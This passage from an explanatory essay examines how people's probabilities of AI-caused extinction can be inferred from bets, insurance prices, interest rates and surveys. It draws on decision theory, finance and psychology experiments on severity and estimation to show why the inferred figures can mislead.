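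Tsakas has another kind of proxy that needs only a piece of news, so it can be used for doom, where a drug trial is impossible. The experimenter tells Ann that an unnamed source has predicted doom, and that the source is equally likely to be a leading forecaster or a machine that makes random predictions. Suppose she would raise her credence to 40% if she knew it was the forecaster, and keep it at 20% if she knew it was the machine. She will then say that the source was the forecaster with probability 67% if doom comes and 43% if it doesn't. The experimenter can work backward from those answers to her original 20%. The experimenter must specify that half of the sources *that predicted doom* are forecasters, not half of all sources. Otherwise, the odds for this source would depend on how likely Ann thinks doom is, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out.

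Small mistakes in a person's answer can change the inferred credence a good deal. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40%, her inferred credence would have been under 6% instead of 10%. People are often bad at this kind of reasoning, so Tsakas suggests first measuring their errors on practice problems and then correcting for them.

### Whether choices define credence

All these methods try to infer credences from choices. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that the meaning of credence doesn't depend on choice. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences but still finds some things more likely than others. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg added in 2011 that representation theorems such as Savage's can't define credence, because choosing *as if* one had a certain credence isn't the same as having it, and because real people violate the axioms.

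On this view, a credence is a state of mind that affects much more than betting. Suppose Ann reaches her 20% by giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving within the relevant period, and doom a 40% chance if it does. If somebody persuades her that superintelligence is only half as likely as she thought, her probability of doom should fall to 10%. She should also be more surprised than Ben if the danger passes. Her speech, reasoning and surprise are all evidence of what she believes, even if she never bets.

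Theorists who regard these probabilities as a convenient normalisation would reply that we can observe only preferences, so saying that Ann "actually" believes 20% adds nothing when Ben makes all the same bets. Baccelli quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who holds that true probability makes sense only if one takes it as a starting point "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports".

Tsakas answers that some people need the belief itself, as in the example of the investor and the property expert. Suppose the paralysed man's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on the man's wife to judge that chance. If the employer used the 90% inferred from her insurance choices, he would extend the contract, although she thinks recovery very unlikely. As a compromise, Tsakas suggests that sceptics could keep his method but drop the word "actual"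 and treat the 10% as a number in a larger model that also covers bets on the drug. But he concedes that choices can refute the claim that something is a proxy and never verify it. A sceptic can therefore accept the mathematics and still deny that it reveals what the wife believes.

The employer's case is still hard for the sceptic to explain away, and extinction is harder. Savage's procedure gives a P(doom) of zero to people who expect money to be useless after extinction. If choices define credence, that figure is correct even for a woman who has spent twenty years arguing that extinction is nearly certain. It is much more natural to say that she has a high credence that her bets don't show.

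### When nobody is left to collect

Hypothetical lotteries, like ordinary bets, cannot show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is if every prize is worthless after extinction. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises Karni and Schmeidler's result, but the credence is unique only within a certain set of states, which cannot include a state where all prizes are equally worthless. The lotteries could still show how bad she thinks extinction would be, through the chance of it she would accept in return for some great benefit, and how she divides her credence among the futures in which people survive.

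Lu's method would fail even if the world could face the danger many times, because the price of a ticket on extinction is zero before and after any news. Tsakas's coin tosses would reveal that a report of zero is too low, which was already known. His proxy method uses two answers, one about the source if humanity survives and one about the source if it doesn't. Ann would still have a reason to be accurate in the first, but no payment could reward her for accuracy in the second. Her first answer, 43%, fits a credence in extinction of 1% as well as one of 90%.

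Drèze's switch comes closest to still working, because the economist measured Ann's demand only in dollars she would receive if doom did not come. He could no longer use tickets on doom to check how strong the switch was, so he would have to know that she believed it halved the risk. If he knew that, he could still infer a credence of 20% from a demand that grew by $12.50 per $100. But nobody has such a switch, and few people would name a price for leaving it alone if that meant a higher chance of extinction. The economist could ask Ann to imagine one, but he would then be relying on her word, just as if he had asked for her P(doom).

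## How caution can pass for a higher probability

Ann's bets made her look less worried about doom than she was. Caution can instead make a person's probability look higher than it is. Suppose Greta owns an orchard and thinks there is a 5% chance that a late frost will destroy this year's crop. An insurer sells tickets that pay $1 if it does. If Greta were neutral about risk and a dollar were worth the same to her in either case, she would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket. Economists have at least four theories under which she would pay up to roughly 10 to 30 cents while still believing the chance is 5%. An observer who read that price as her probability would think she was less cautious and more pessimistic about frost than she is.

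### Extra weight for the worst outcome

The economist John Quiggin published a *rank-dependent* theory of choice in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defended a version of it in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It starts from an unusual way of writing expected utility, which M-Phi's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Greta is sure of getting at least the worst outcome. To its utility she adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's change is to pass these probabilities through a function r first. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes r as turning probabilities into decision weights. With only two outcomes,

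value = u(worst) + r(probability of the better outcome) × [u(best) − u(worst)].

Suppose that r(x) = x², so Greta squares the probability of the better outcome. Her 95% chance of keeping the crop then gets a weight of 0.95² = 0.9025. That leaves a weight of 9.75% for the frost, so she will pay 9.75 cents for a ticket. Someone who took probabilities at face value and thought a frost 9.75% likely would pay the same.

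The weights still look like a forecast when there are more outcomes, because they add up to 100%. If Greta also sees a 15% chance of hail that ruins half the crop, the frost gets 9.75%, the hail gets 0.95² − 0.80² = 26.25%, and a full crop gets the remaining 64%. The weights depend on how the outcomes rank, not on how far apart they are, so a frost that also killed the trees would still get 9.75%.

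Because r also applies to known probabilities, an observer could measure it by offering Greta lotteries with stated odds, and then work back from 9.75% to 5%. The next kind of caution appears only when the probabilities are unknown.

### A range of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences, because avoiding a bet on red there implies a probability below 50%, while avoiding a bet on black implies one above 50%.

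In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained such preferences with the rule that Baccelli hoped to exploit: people judge every bet by the least favourable probability in a range. If Greta thinks the chance of a frost could be anything from 1% to 20%, she acts on 20% when she buys insurance. A less extreme rule mixes the worst case with the best:

decision weight = α × 20% + (1 − α) × 1%,

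where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much she dislikes ambiguity. An even mix, with α = 0.5, gives 10.5%.

An observer would like to know both her range and her α, but they can offset each other. Take two other growers:

- Hugo has a range of 1% to 20% and an α of 0.75.
- Ines has a range of 5.75% to 15.25% and an α of 1.

Hugo's weight for a frost is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 1% = 15.25%, the same as Ines's. If they sold imported fruit and stood to gain from a frost, the worst case would be a low chance of frost, and both would act on 5.75%. They would therefore make the same choice on any bet about the frost, even though Hugo has a much wider range and Ines dislikes ambiguity more. With an α of 0.5, Hugo would act on 10.5% whether a frost would hurt or help him, and would look like someone with a precise credence and no dislike of ambiguity.

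In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2004), Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci tried to separate the range of probabilities a person considers possible from her attitude to ambiguity. They say she clearly prefers one option to another only if she still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third option, whatever that third option is. Her range is then the set of probabilities that fits all her clear preferences. This procedure gives a range of 5.75% to 15.25% for both Hugo and Ines. The result is correct for Ines, but Hugo's actual range is wider and he dislikes ambiguity less than the result implies. The definition is reasonable for describing choices, but finding out what Hugo considers possible would require asking him.

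### Planning for a wrong forecast

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from engineering, *robust control*, for people who have one forecast but fear that it is wrong. Greta imagines an opponent who can change her 5% to whatever would hurt her most. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the distance from her forecast, at a rate θ (the Greek letter theta). A high θ means that she trusts the forecast. The opponent's best move is to multiply the odds of a frost by exp(loss/θ), where exp is the exponential function, so that she plans for a probability of

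q = p × exp(loss/θ) / [p × exp(loss/θ) + 1 − p].

If loss/θ is 2, the multiplier is about 7.39. Odds of 1 to 19 become 7.39 to 19, a probability of 28%, so Greta will pay 28 cents for a first ticket.

Here the size of the loss matters as well as its rank. If the loss doubled and Greta trusted her forecast as much as before, she would act on a probability of 74%. When extinction is at stake, the tilt can far outweigh the forecast. If loss/θ were 20, a planner who put the probability of doom at one in a million would act on 99.8%.

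Hansen and Sargent suggest limiting the tilt by choosing θ so that the available data could not easily rule out the imagined forecast. Forty years of weather records would limit Greta's tilt, since a 5% chance implies about two frosts in that time and a 28% chance about eleven. There are no such records for superintelligence. An observer who saw only Greta's bets also couldn't tell whether she doubted the 5% or trusted it completely and disliked risk more, because she would make the same bets either way.

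### When a dollar is worth more after a disaster

The fourth explanation needs no unusual theory of choice. Without her crop Greta would be poor, and an extra dollar might do her four times as much good. Her price for a ticket is then

(0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.20/1.15,

or about 17 cents. This is Ann's case in reverse, since Ann expected dollars to lose value after doom.

Financial economists call the 17% a *risk-neutral probability*, because an investor who didn't mind risk would have to believe the chance was 17% to pay the same price. They routinely calculate such probabilities from the prices of options, contracts that pay out if shares rise or fall past a set level. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, points out that option prices imply a higher chance of a 25% fall in US shares within a month than past returns do. Investors may expect crashes to be more frequent than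 they have been, or be willing to pay extra for protection.

We can investigate Greta's price by giving her insurance and seeing how the price changes. The table shows what she would pay for one more ticket under each theory.

| Why Greta pays more than 5 cents | With no cover | With the whole crop covered | With far more cover than the crop is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| She squares probabilities | 9.75 cents | 0.25 cents | 0.25 cents |
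| She acts on the worst of a range from 1% to 20% | 20 cents | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| She fears that her forecast is wrong | 28 cents | 5 cents | Less than 5 cents |
| She would be poor after a frost | 17 cents | 5 cents | Less than 5 cents |

In the bottom two rows, full cover makes her equally well off with or without a frost, and her price equals her credence. In the top two rows, her price drops abruptly once a frost would leave her better off than no frost would, because the frost is no longer the worst outcome.

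The change in odds that Baccelli hoped to use doesn't occur with doom, because no insurer can make extinction as good as survival. Even in a milder catastrophe, a winning ticket would hardly make up for the other losses. Doom therefore stays the worst outcome whichever side of a bet a person takes, and she gives it the same extra weight either way. Her prices for tickets on doom and against it add up to exactly $1, as they would if the inflated figure were her credence.

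### Recovering probabilities from prices

Ross thought that investors' beliefs could nevertheless be recovered from prices, given enough of them. Suppose that times are either good or bad, and that tickets paying $1 next period have these prices:

| | Pays if times are good next period | Pays if times are bad next period |
|---|---|---|
| Price in good times | 76 cents | 16 cents |
| Price in bad times | 10 cents | 40 cents |

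In good times, the risk-neutral probability of bad times next period is 16/(76 + 16), or 17%. To find the probability that investors actually hold, let k be the value of a dollar in bad times compared with good times, and let δ be the factor by which investors discount the next period out of impatience. Each price is δ times the probability times the relative value of the dollar. The probabilities must add up to 1 from either starting point, so

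(0.76 + 0.16/k)/δ = 1 and (0.10k + 0.40)/δ = 1.

The only positive solution is k = 4 and δ = 0.8. The probability of going from good times to bad is therefore 0.16/(0.8 × 4), which is 5%. Ross proved that the solution is unique for any number of states, if every state can eventually lead to every other and the value of a dollar depends only on the current state.

*Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) showed that the method can go wrong when that last assumption fails. Suppose that every crash makes people permanently poorer, and that the chance of another is always 5%. Tickets on a crash then cost 16 cents and tickets on no crash 76 cents, in good times and bad. Ross's equations give k = 1 and a probability of 17%. Investors appear to have no caution because all of it has been counted as part of their beliefs. The recovered probability "absorbs long-term risk adjustments",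 as QuantEcon's *Misspecified recovery* puts it. A later paper, *Generalized Recovery* (2015), drops Ross's assumption that the same probabilities apply in every period, but its method needs prices for more maturities than there are states.

Ross's method could not detect a risk of extinction even if his assumptions held for everything else. Ross mentions that an earlier draft extended the theorem to a state that nobody can leave, but extinction also makes money worthless, so a ticket that pays out only in extinction would cost nothing. If investors came to expect a 10% chance of extinction each period, all four prices in the table would fall by a tenth. The equations would still give k = 4 and a 5% chance of bad times, but δ would fall from 0.8 to 0.72, so the investors' fear of extinction would look like impatience.

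### Interest rates and AI

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to infer beliefs about AI. People who expect to be dead in twenty years have little reason to save, as do people who expect AI to make them rich. If enough of them stop saving, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. A bond's price can respond to the fear of extinction, unlike the price of a bet on extinction, because buying a bond means giving up money that the buyer could enjoy today.

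Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) begins with a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here ρ is impatience plus the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1.05% a year, which would raise the rate only from 2% to about 3%.

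Growth of 2% with no risk of extinction would also give 3%, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether investors fear extinction or expect growth. Caution also pushes rates down, because people who are unsure about their future income save more. A fuller version of the formula accounts for this by subtracting Var/(2σ²), where Var is the variance of consumption growth. If σ is 0.5 and growth typically strays from its average by 10 percentage points, this lowers the rate by 2 points, enough to offset the effect of an 18% chance of extinction over ten years. Caution can therefore conceal investors' fear of extinction, whereas it exaggerated Greta's fear of frost.

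When Chow and colleagues first wrote, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or investors were badly underestimating it. By March 31, 2026, the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, its highest in more than twenty years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was still within the historical range and probably had more to do with monetary policy. He took it as evidence against 30% growth in the near future, but admitted that even 5% growth would be hard to detect. A 10% chance of extinction in a decade would move the rate less than 5% growth would, so Halperin's test is weak evidence of whether investors agree with Hubinger.

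Bond prices have also moved in a direction the simple theory does not predict. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and mainly around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. To explain this fall in a simple model, the average release would have had to lower investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points, or their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 points. It would be odd for investors to make either change on hearing that AI was advancing faster.

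Extinction risk can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability alone would not change the ratio of their prices. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio moved at long maturities.

They discuss several other explanations, including that wealthy people may save their gains from AI and that faster growth may make government debt safer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI can shift wealth from people who buy safe bonds to people who own risky assets. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. To infer beliefs from interest rates, an economist therefore has to know who is buying the bonds and what they stand to lose.

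Prices of shares in AI companies are also hard to interpret, since people might buy the shares as insurance against AI making everyone else poorer. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a 0.5% yearly chance of such an upheaval is enough to make AI shares trade at about 15.5 times their dividends, compared with 11 for other shares. The gap shrinks as extinction becomes more likely, because the insurance would be useless if everyone died.

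### Mixing on purpose

Some economists, including Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, think officials should use probabilities that include investors' caution. In *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2016), he and his colleagues argue that a central bank should weigh the effects of its decisions by risk-neutral probabilities. Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford had warned in 1997 that investors' caution probably contaminated forecasts taken from asset prices. Kocherlakota and his colleagues reply that this caution makes the prices useful, because officials should care more about losses that come when people can least afford them.

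Suppose a safeguard costs $10 whether or not there is a financial crisis, and saves $80 if there is one. At a credence of 5%, the expected saving is only $4, so the safeguard looks wasteful. But if a dollar is worth four times as much to people in a crisis, the risk-neutral probability is 17%, which raises the expected saving to about $14. An official who used the 17% would approve the safeguard, and the public would be glad. Feldman and colleagues compare this to using interest rates to weigh money now against money later, a practice few economists object to.

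Armenter (2015), in *On the Use of Market-Based Probabilities for Policy Decisions*, accepts the argument for small adjustments but shows that it can fail for large yes-or-no decisions. In his example, the chance of heavy rain is 5%. Without a dam, households have an income of 1 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. A dam would raise income by 9.5 if it rains, by preventing floods and watering valuable crops, and lower it by 0.5 if it doesn't. If utility is the logarithm of income, building the dam makes households better off on average. But if households expect the dam, they expect to be rich when it rains, so the risk-neutral probability of rain is only about 2%. An official who relied on that figure would cancel the dam. If households then expected no dam, the risk-neutral probability would rise to 21%, and the official would decide to build it.

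Many proposals for reducing extinction risk, such as halting the development of superintelligence, are large yes-or-no decisions too. Their main benefit also isn't monetary, another case where Armenter finds that the method can mislead. Feldman and colleagues concede that the exact result depends on complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible outcome. For extinction the method breaks down, because the risk-neutral probability is zero. An official who used it would spend nothing on prevention, however likely everyone thought extinction was.

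Officials can be just as cautious while keeping probability and stakes separate. Growiec and Prettner (2026) separate them in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they calculate how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to avoid extinction by AI. They find that even a low probability justifies heavy spending on safety, and sometimes forgoing the technology. A government that followed their advice would look alarmed even if it thought doom quite unlikely.

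### Acting on 28% and saying 5%

All four theories describe what Greta chooses, not what she says. None of them implies that she would tell a neighbour the chance of frost was 10%, 17% or 28%. She could say 5% and still buy the insurance. Robust control even assumes that she starts with a forecast of 5% and uses 28% only for planning.

She might also have no clear sense of the 5% and answer with a number that felt large enough to justify the insurance. When the journalist asked Chloe for a probability, she gave the top of her range, which is the number the most cautious rule would have her act on. Chloe is invented, but psychologists have tested whether real people do this by making an outcome worse while keeping its chances the same.

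## Whether bad outcomes are judged more likely because they are bad

When guessing too low would do much more harm than guessing too high, people may guess high to be safe. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, used this idea, which economists call *asymmetric loss*, to explain why people give higher probabilities for worse outcomes. In one of her examples, a patient hears that she has a "slight chance" of skin cancer and has to guess what percentage the doctor means. If she guesses too low, she may skip her check-ups and die. If she guesses too high, she goes to a few unnecessary check-ups. She therefore has much more reason to guess high than she would if the doctor were talking about an upset stomach.

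### How far to lean

A simple version of the idea is easy to calculate. Say the patient thinks the doctor's figure could be anything from 0% to 20%, with every value equally likely, and each percentage point of underestimation costs her k times as much as a point of overestimation. Let r be her answer and F(r) the probability that the doctor's figure is below r. If she raises r by a small step, she overestimates by one step more with probability F(r), and underestimates by one step less with probability 1 − F(r). Raising r pays as long as k × [1 − F(r)] is greater than F(r), so she should stop when

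k × [1 − F(r)] = F(r), which gives F(r) = k/(k + 1).

With k = 4, her best answer is 16%, which has a four-fifths chance of being too high. Her median is 10%, which is as likely to be too high as too low. If each point of overestimation counts as a loss of 1 unit, her average loss would be 12.5 units if she answered 10% and 8 units if she answered 16%.

How far she leans depends on how unsure she is as well as on k. If she had narrowed the doctor's figure to between 8% and 12%, her best answer with the same k would be only 11.2%. If the doctor had simply said "10%", she would have no reason to move from it. With the original range and a k of 1/4, she would lean the other way, and her best answer would be 4%. Weber therefore expected the effect to vanish when the two mistakes were equally bad, and to reverse when overestimates were worse.

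The patient's credence that she will get skin cancer is still 10%, the average of the figures she considers possible. Using 16% to decide whether to book a check-up would therefore count the stakes twice. The higher figure is useful only if whoever acts on it would otherwise give the stakes too little weight.

People adjust their price estimates in a similar way. In a 1979 experiment by Michael Birnbaum and Steven Stegner, participants judged the "true" value of a used car while acting for either the buyer or the seller. The buyers' agents gave more weight to low estimates, and the sellers' agents gave more weight to high ones. Weber illustrates this with an old Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. Someone who trusts the mechanic more might settle on $2,150 if he had no stake in the sale, $2,025 if he were buying and $2,275 if he were selling.

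### Poisoned apples

Weber's idea is hard to test on real dangers, because terrible events are usually rarer than mild ones. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, solved this problem by having everyone judge the same probability. His online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. Some read that the yellow trees bore fatally poisonous fruit, and the others read that the fruit was merely sour. They estimated how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick one of these apples if she chose a tree at random. The grid had too many cells to count quickly, but it contained all the information needed for the estimate.

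The people who read about poison gave higher estimates. Harris then used a story in which a plane running out of fuel had to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb would be harmless if it fell in the river and explode if it fell on land, which was either a crowded city or empty fields. This time the severity of the outcome made no difference to the estimates.

| Experiment | People analysed | Share of the variation between people that went with severity |
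|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | 9% |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | 4% |
| Orchard, with new colours and proportions | 227 | 2% |
| Bomber | 61 | 0.1% (not significant) |
| Bomber, with a grid over the map | 110 | 0.4% (not significant) |

Harris's statistics imply that poison raised the average estimate by about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in the next two.

He thought the stories differed because the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, whereas nobody could do anything about the bomb. An underestimate does harm only if someone might act on it. To test this, he gave 192 people the poison story in two versions. In one, the farmer had run out of ways to keep her away. In the other, the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her. Estimates were about 3 points higher in the version with the fence.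 Fear alone would not explain this, since people tend to be more afraid when they can do nothing.

A last experiment asked 205 people how likely debris from air force training flights was to fall on either a town or a wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force could still choose another site, and had no significant effect when it couldn't. But the difference between those two results was not statistically significant, which weakens the support for Harris's explanation. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports the orchard and air force experiments and concludes that severity does not bias probability estimates in itself. The two bomber experiments appear only in the thesis.

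Later results make the role of control more doubtful. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), which Harris co-wrote, 389 Americans estimated the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on a city's water supply, and the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die. They gave higher estimates when the container held poison and when the sixes would cost someone $100. The falling container is very similar to the bomb, and nobody could stop either of them.

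The same paper describes a game with real money, which 200 people on a London campus either played or heard about. A player would draw a counter four times from a bag of six, putting it back each time. When drawing the one red counter meant losing £5, people put the chance of drawing it at least once at 45.7% on average, compared with 37.2% when nothing was at stake. The correct answer is about 52%, so the threat of a loss brought their estimates closer to it. However, severity had no overall effect when the experimenters repeated the game with better instructions and usable data from 189 participants. The experiments suggest a small effect that doesn't always appear, and they leave it unclear whether the effect depends on someone having control over the outcome.

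### Sea levels and storm warnings

In 2011, Harris and Adam Corner asked people to translate into a number the statement that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". People gave higher numbers when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. The event was the same in both versions, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

Politeness could also raise the probability a patient infers from a doctor's words. Harris quotes an example by the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert: "Your bad breath is possibly the reason people shun you". Listeners wouldn't take "possibly" literally. A patient who hears that cancer is "possible" may likewise suspect that the doctor is being kind, and infer a higher probability to correct for it. Politeness is a much less plausible explanation for a statement about the sea.

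Professionals can also judge bad outcomes more likely because they are bad. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) reports two studies of 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They read about possible effects of heavy rain, each with a stated likelihood such as 60–80%, and marked a warning on a chart with separate axes for likelihood and severity. They could therefore show how bad an effect would be without changing its likelihood, but the 213 people in the main study still tended to put severe effects in a higher likelihood category than minor effects with the same percentages. Severity accounted for about 17% of the variation that other factors left unexplained.

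In the main study, the effect was clear in Vietnam and Indonesia but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. A pilot study of 150 people had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. The email inviting Filipino forecasters to the main study mistakenly included the research questions, which may have made the forecasters wary. Severe effects of rain are also rarer than minor ones, so some forecasters may have meant only that a probability such as 40% was high for something so unusual.

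When the same professionals later translated warnings into percentages, they again gave higher numbers for severe effects. A forecaster may therefore overstate the likelihood of a dangerous storm when choosing a category, and the reader may overestimate it further when interpreting the warning.

### Hope and excitement

Wishful thinking would have the opposite effect. If people believed what they wanted to believe, they would underestimate the chance of poison and overestimate the chance of a prize. There is surprisingly little evidence for this. Harris reports that a 2007 review of the experiments by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found little sign that wanting an outcome directly raises people's estimates of its probability. In 1995, Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgements using coloured grids like Harris's, but with money as the prize. Good outcomes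 got higher estimates than neutral ones in only 30% of these judgements. Harris suspected that money was too dull a prize and tried more emotional stories about good outcomes, but found no effect in four experiments.

Strong feelings, whether positive or negative, might also make an outcome seem more likely. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people with a stake in an outcome become aroused and mistake their arousal for a sign that it will happen. In the dice experiments behind this theory, participants received $3, which they would lose if enough sixes came up. But de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the results, and their combined analysis favoured the view that arousal has no such effect.

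If these theories applied to AI, they would predict different errors for extinction than for a wonderful outcome, such as a cure for every disease.

| Theory | Estimate for extinction | Estimate for the wonderful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric loss, according to Weber | Usually too high | Usually too high |
| Asymmetric loss, according to Harris | Too high if someone can act on it | Unaffected |
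| Wishful thinking | Too low | Too high |
| Arousal | Too high | Too high |

Weber thought that underestimating the probability of good outcomes is also harmful, because optimism can help bring them about. Harris replied that missing out on a benefit isn't a harm.

### Whether the belief moves

The patient who answers 16% might have come to believe that the doctor meant 16%. Or she might still believe the doctor meant 10% and say 16% to be safe, perhaps without noticing. Weber's description fits a change in belief. She suggests that people start from a best guess and adjust it by imagining other values, and that fear makes them imagine more high values than low ones.

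Harris leans the same way but says the question is hard to decide. He points out that the participants who wrote to him afterwards wanted to know only how accurate they had been, which would be odd if they had exaggerated on purpose. He also cites a 1999 experiment in which William Bottom and Paul Paese had pairs of people bargain over a used truck. While bargaining, each side privately estimated the worst price the other would accept. These estimates were too hopeful, even though the other side never saw them. Even when their opponents revealed the real figure, some people stuck to their estimates and concluded that the opponents were lying.

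However, Harris's experiments fit equally well with the view that participants changed their answers without changing their beliefs. In the version with the electric fence, the farmer could still act, but he had also asked the participants for an estimate to help him decide. The air force asked for advice too. Someone advising on a child's safety has a reason to err on the high side whatever she believes. The experiments changed both things at once, so they can't show whether the possibility of action altered people's beliefs or the request for advice altered their answers.

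The weather study shows that people can skew a report without realising it. About 71% of the forecasters said they would never choose the inflated warning in an example, and how often they said they would inflate warnings had no relation to how often they did. Yet they could see the correct percentages as they chose, and presumably still believed them.

Guessing games separate the two more clearly. People asked to predict whether they will draw a marked card from a pack say yes more often if the card wins them something. Windschitl and colleagues argued that these people know they are guessing optimistically and keep a realistic view of the odds. An experimenter could check for something similar in the orchard by letting participants choose between $10 if a randomly chosen tree is yellow and $10 if a wheel with known odds stops on red. The odds of red at which they find the two bets equally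 attractive would show how likely they think a yellow tree is. Because the poisoned apples are imaginary, $10 is worth the same to participants whichever tree comes up, so the problem with Ann's bets on doom doesn't arise. If poison raised the probabilities they stated but not these odds, it would have changed only what they reported.

In a cheaper test, the farmer would build his fence in every version but ask for advice in only one. If people gave higher probabilities only when he asked, that would suggest a change in what they reported rather than in what they believed, although it wouldn't prove that they were exaggerating deliberately.

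### From orchards to extinction

Most of Harris's participants were internet volunteers who spent about three minutes on an imaginary orchard. The largest real loss in these experiments was £5. AI researchers, by contrast, have often thought about their estimates for years, and the lives at stake include their own. The weather study suggests that professional experience doesn't remove the effect, but its participants chose categories for invented storms rather than working out the probabilities themselves.

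In theory, the effect should be larger for extinction than for apples, because experts are very unsure of the probability, people can still do something about it, and governments and journalists ask experts for advice. If underestimating would do enough harm, the formula gives a number near the top of the range. With k = 99, somebody who thought the right figure could be anywhere from 0% to 90% should say 89%. Few researchers give such high numbers. The typical answers to the extinction questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) were 5% and 10%, so most respondents either had much lower ranges in mind or were not following the formula with a k near 99.

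Perhaps experts worry more about overestimating the risk than underestimating it. An underestimate of extinction risk could be disastrous for humanity, but the expert who makes it would face little blame, since no one would survive to criticize her. An overestimate can lose her the respect of colleagues or lead people to ignore her next warning. If those consequences matter more to her, asymmetric loss would make her P(doom) too low. The weather study raises the same possibility for red warnings, which are so expensive and disruptive that forecasters might prefer to err on the low side.

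People may overestimate the chance of an unlikely event even when its severity doesn't affect their judgment. In Harris's first two orchard experiments, participants who read about sour apples put the chance at 13% on average when fewer than 5% of the trees were bad. They could answer only in steps of 5 points, which probably added to the error. Still, the error is larger than the 5 points that estimates rose in the first experiment when the apples were poisonous. Older studies of experts often don't separate the effect of severity from the effect of rarity. For example, radiographers overestimated the chance that a growth was malignant, but malignant growths are rare as well as dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely and says 10% might likewise be overestimating a small probability, whatever she feels about the outcome.

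No published experiment appears to have varied how bad an AI outcome would be while keeping its chances the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave respondents different questions about extinction, which varied in cause and time limit but not in severity. The closest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Comparing the panel's answers across levels can't show whether anyone gave a catastrophe a higher number because it was worse, since a catastrophe and a minor harm are different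 events with different chances.

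## What AI surveys asked, and how wording changed the answers

Some of the spread in P(doom) figures comes from differences in the event, the time horizon and the assumed conditions, and anyone comparing figures should check for these before attributing a gap to caution or campaigning. Some surveys can help show the effect of wording because the researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. Any difference between the groups' answers must then come from the wording or chance.

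### Four versions of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which 2,778 researchers answered. Nearly all of them estimated the probability that the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents had to assume such machines would exist one day. Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

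| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

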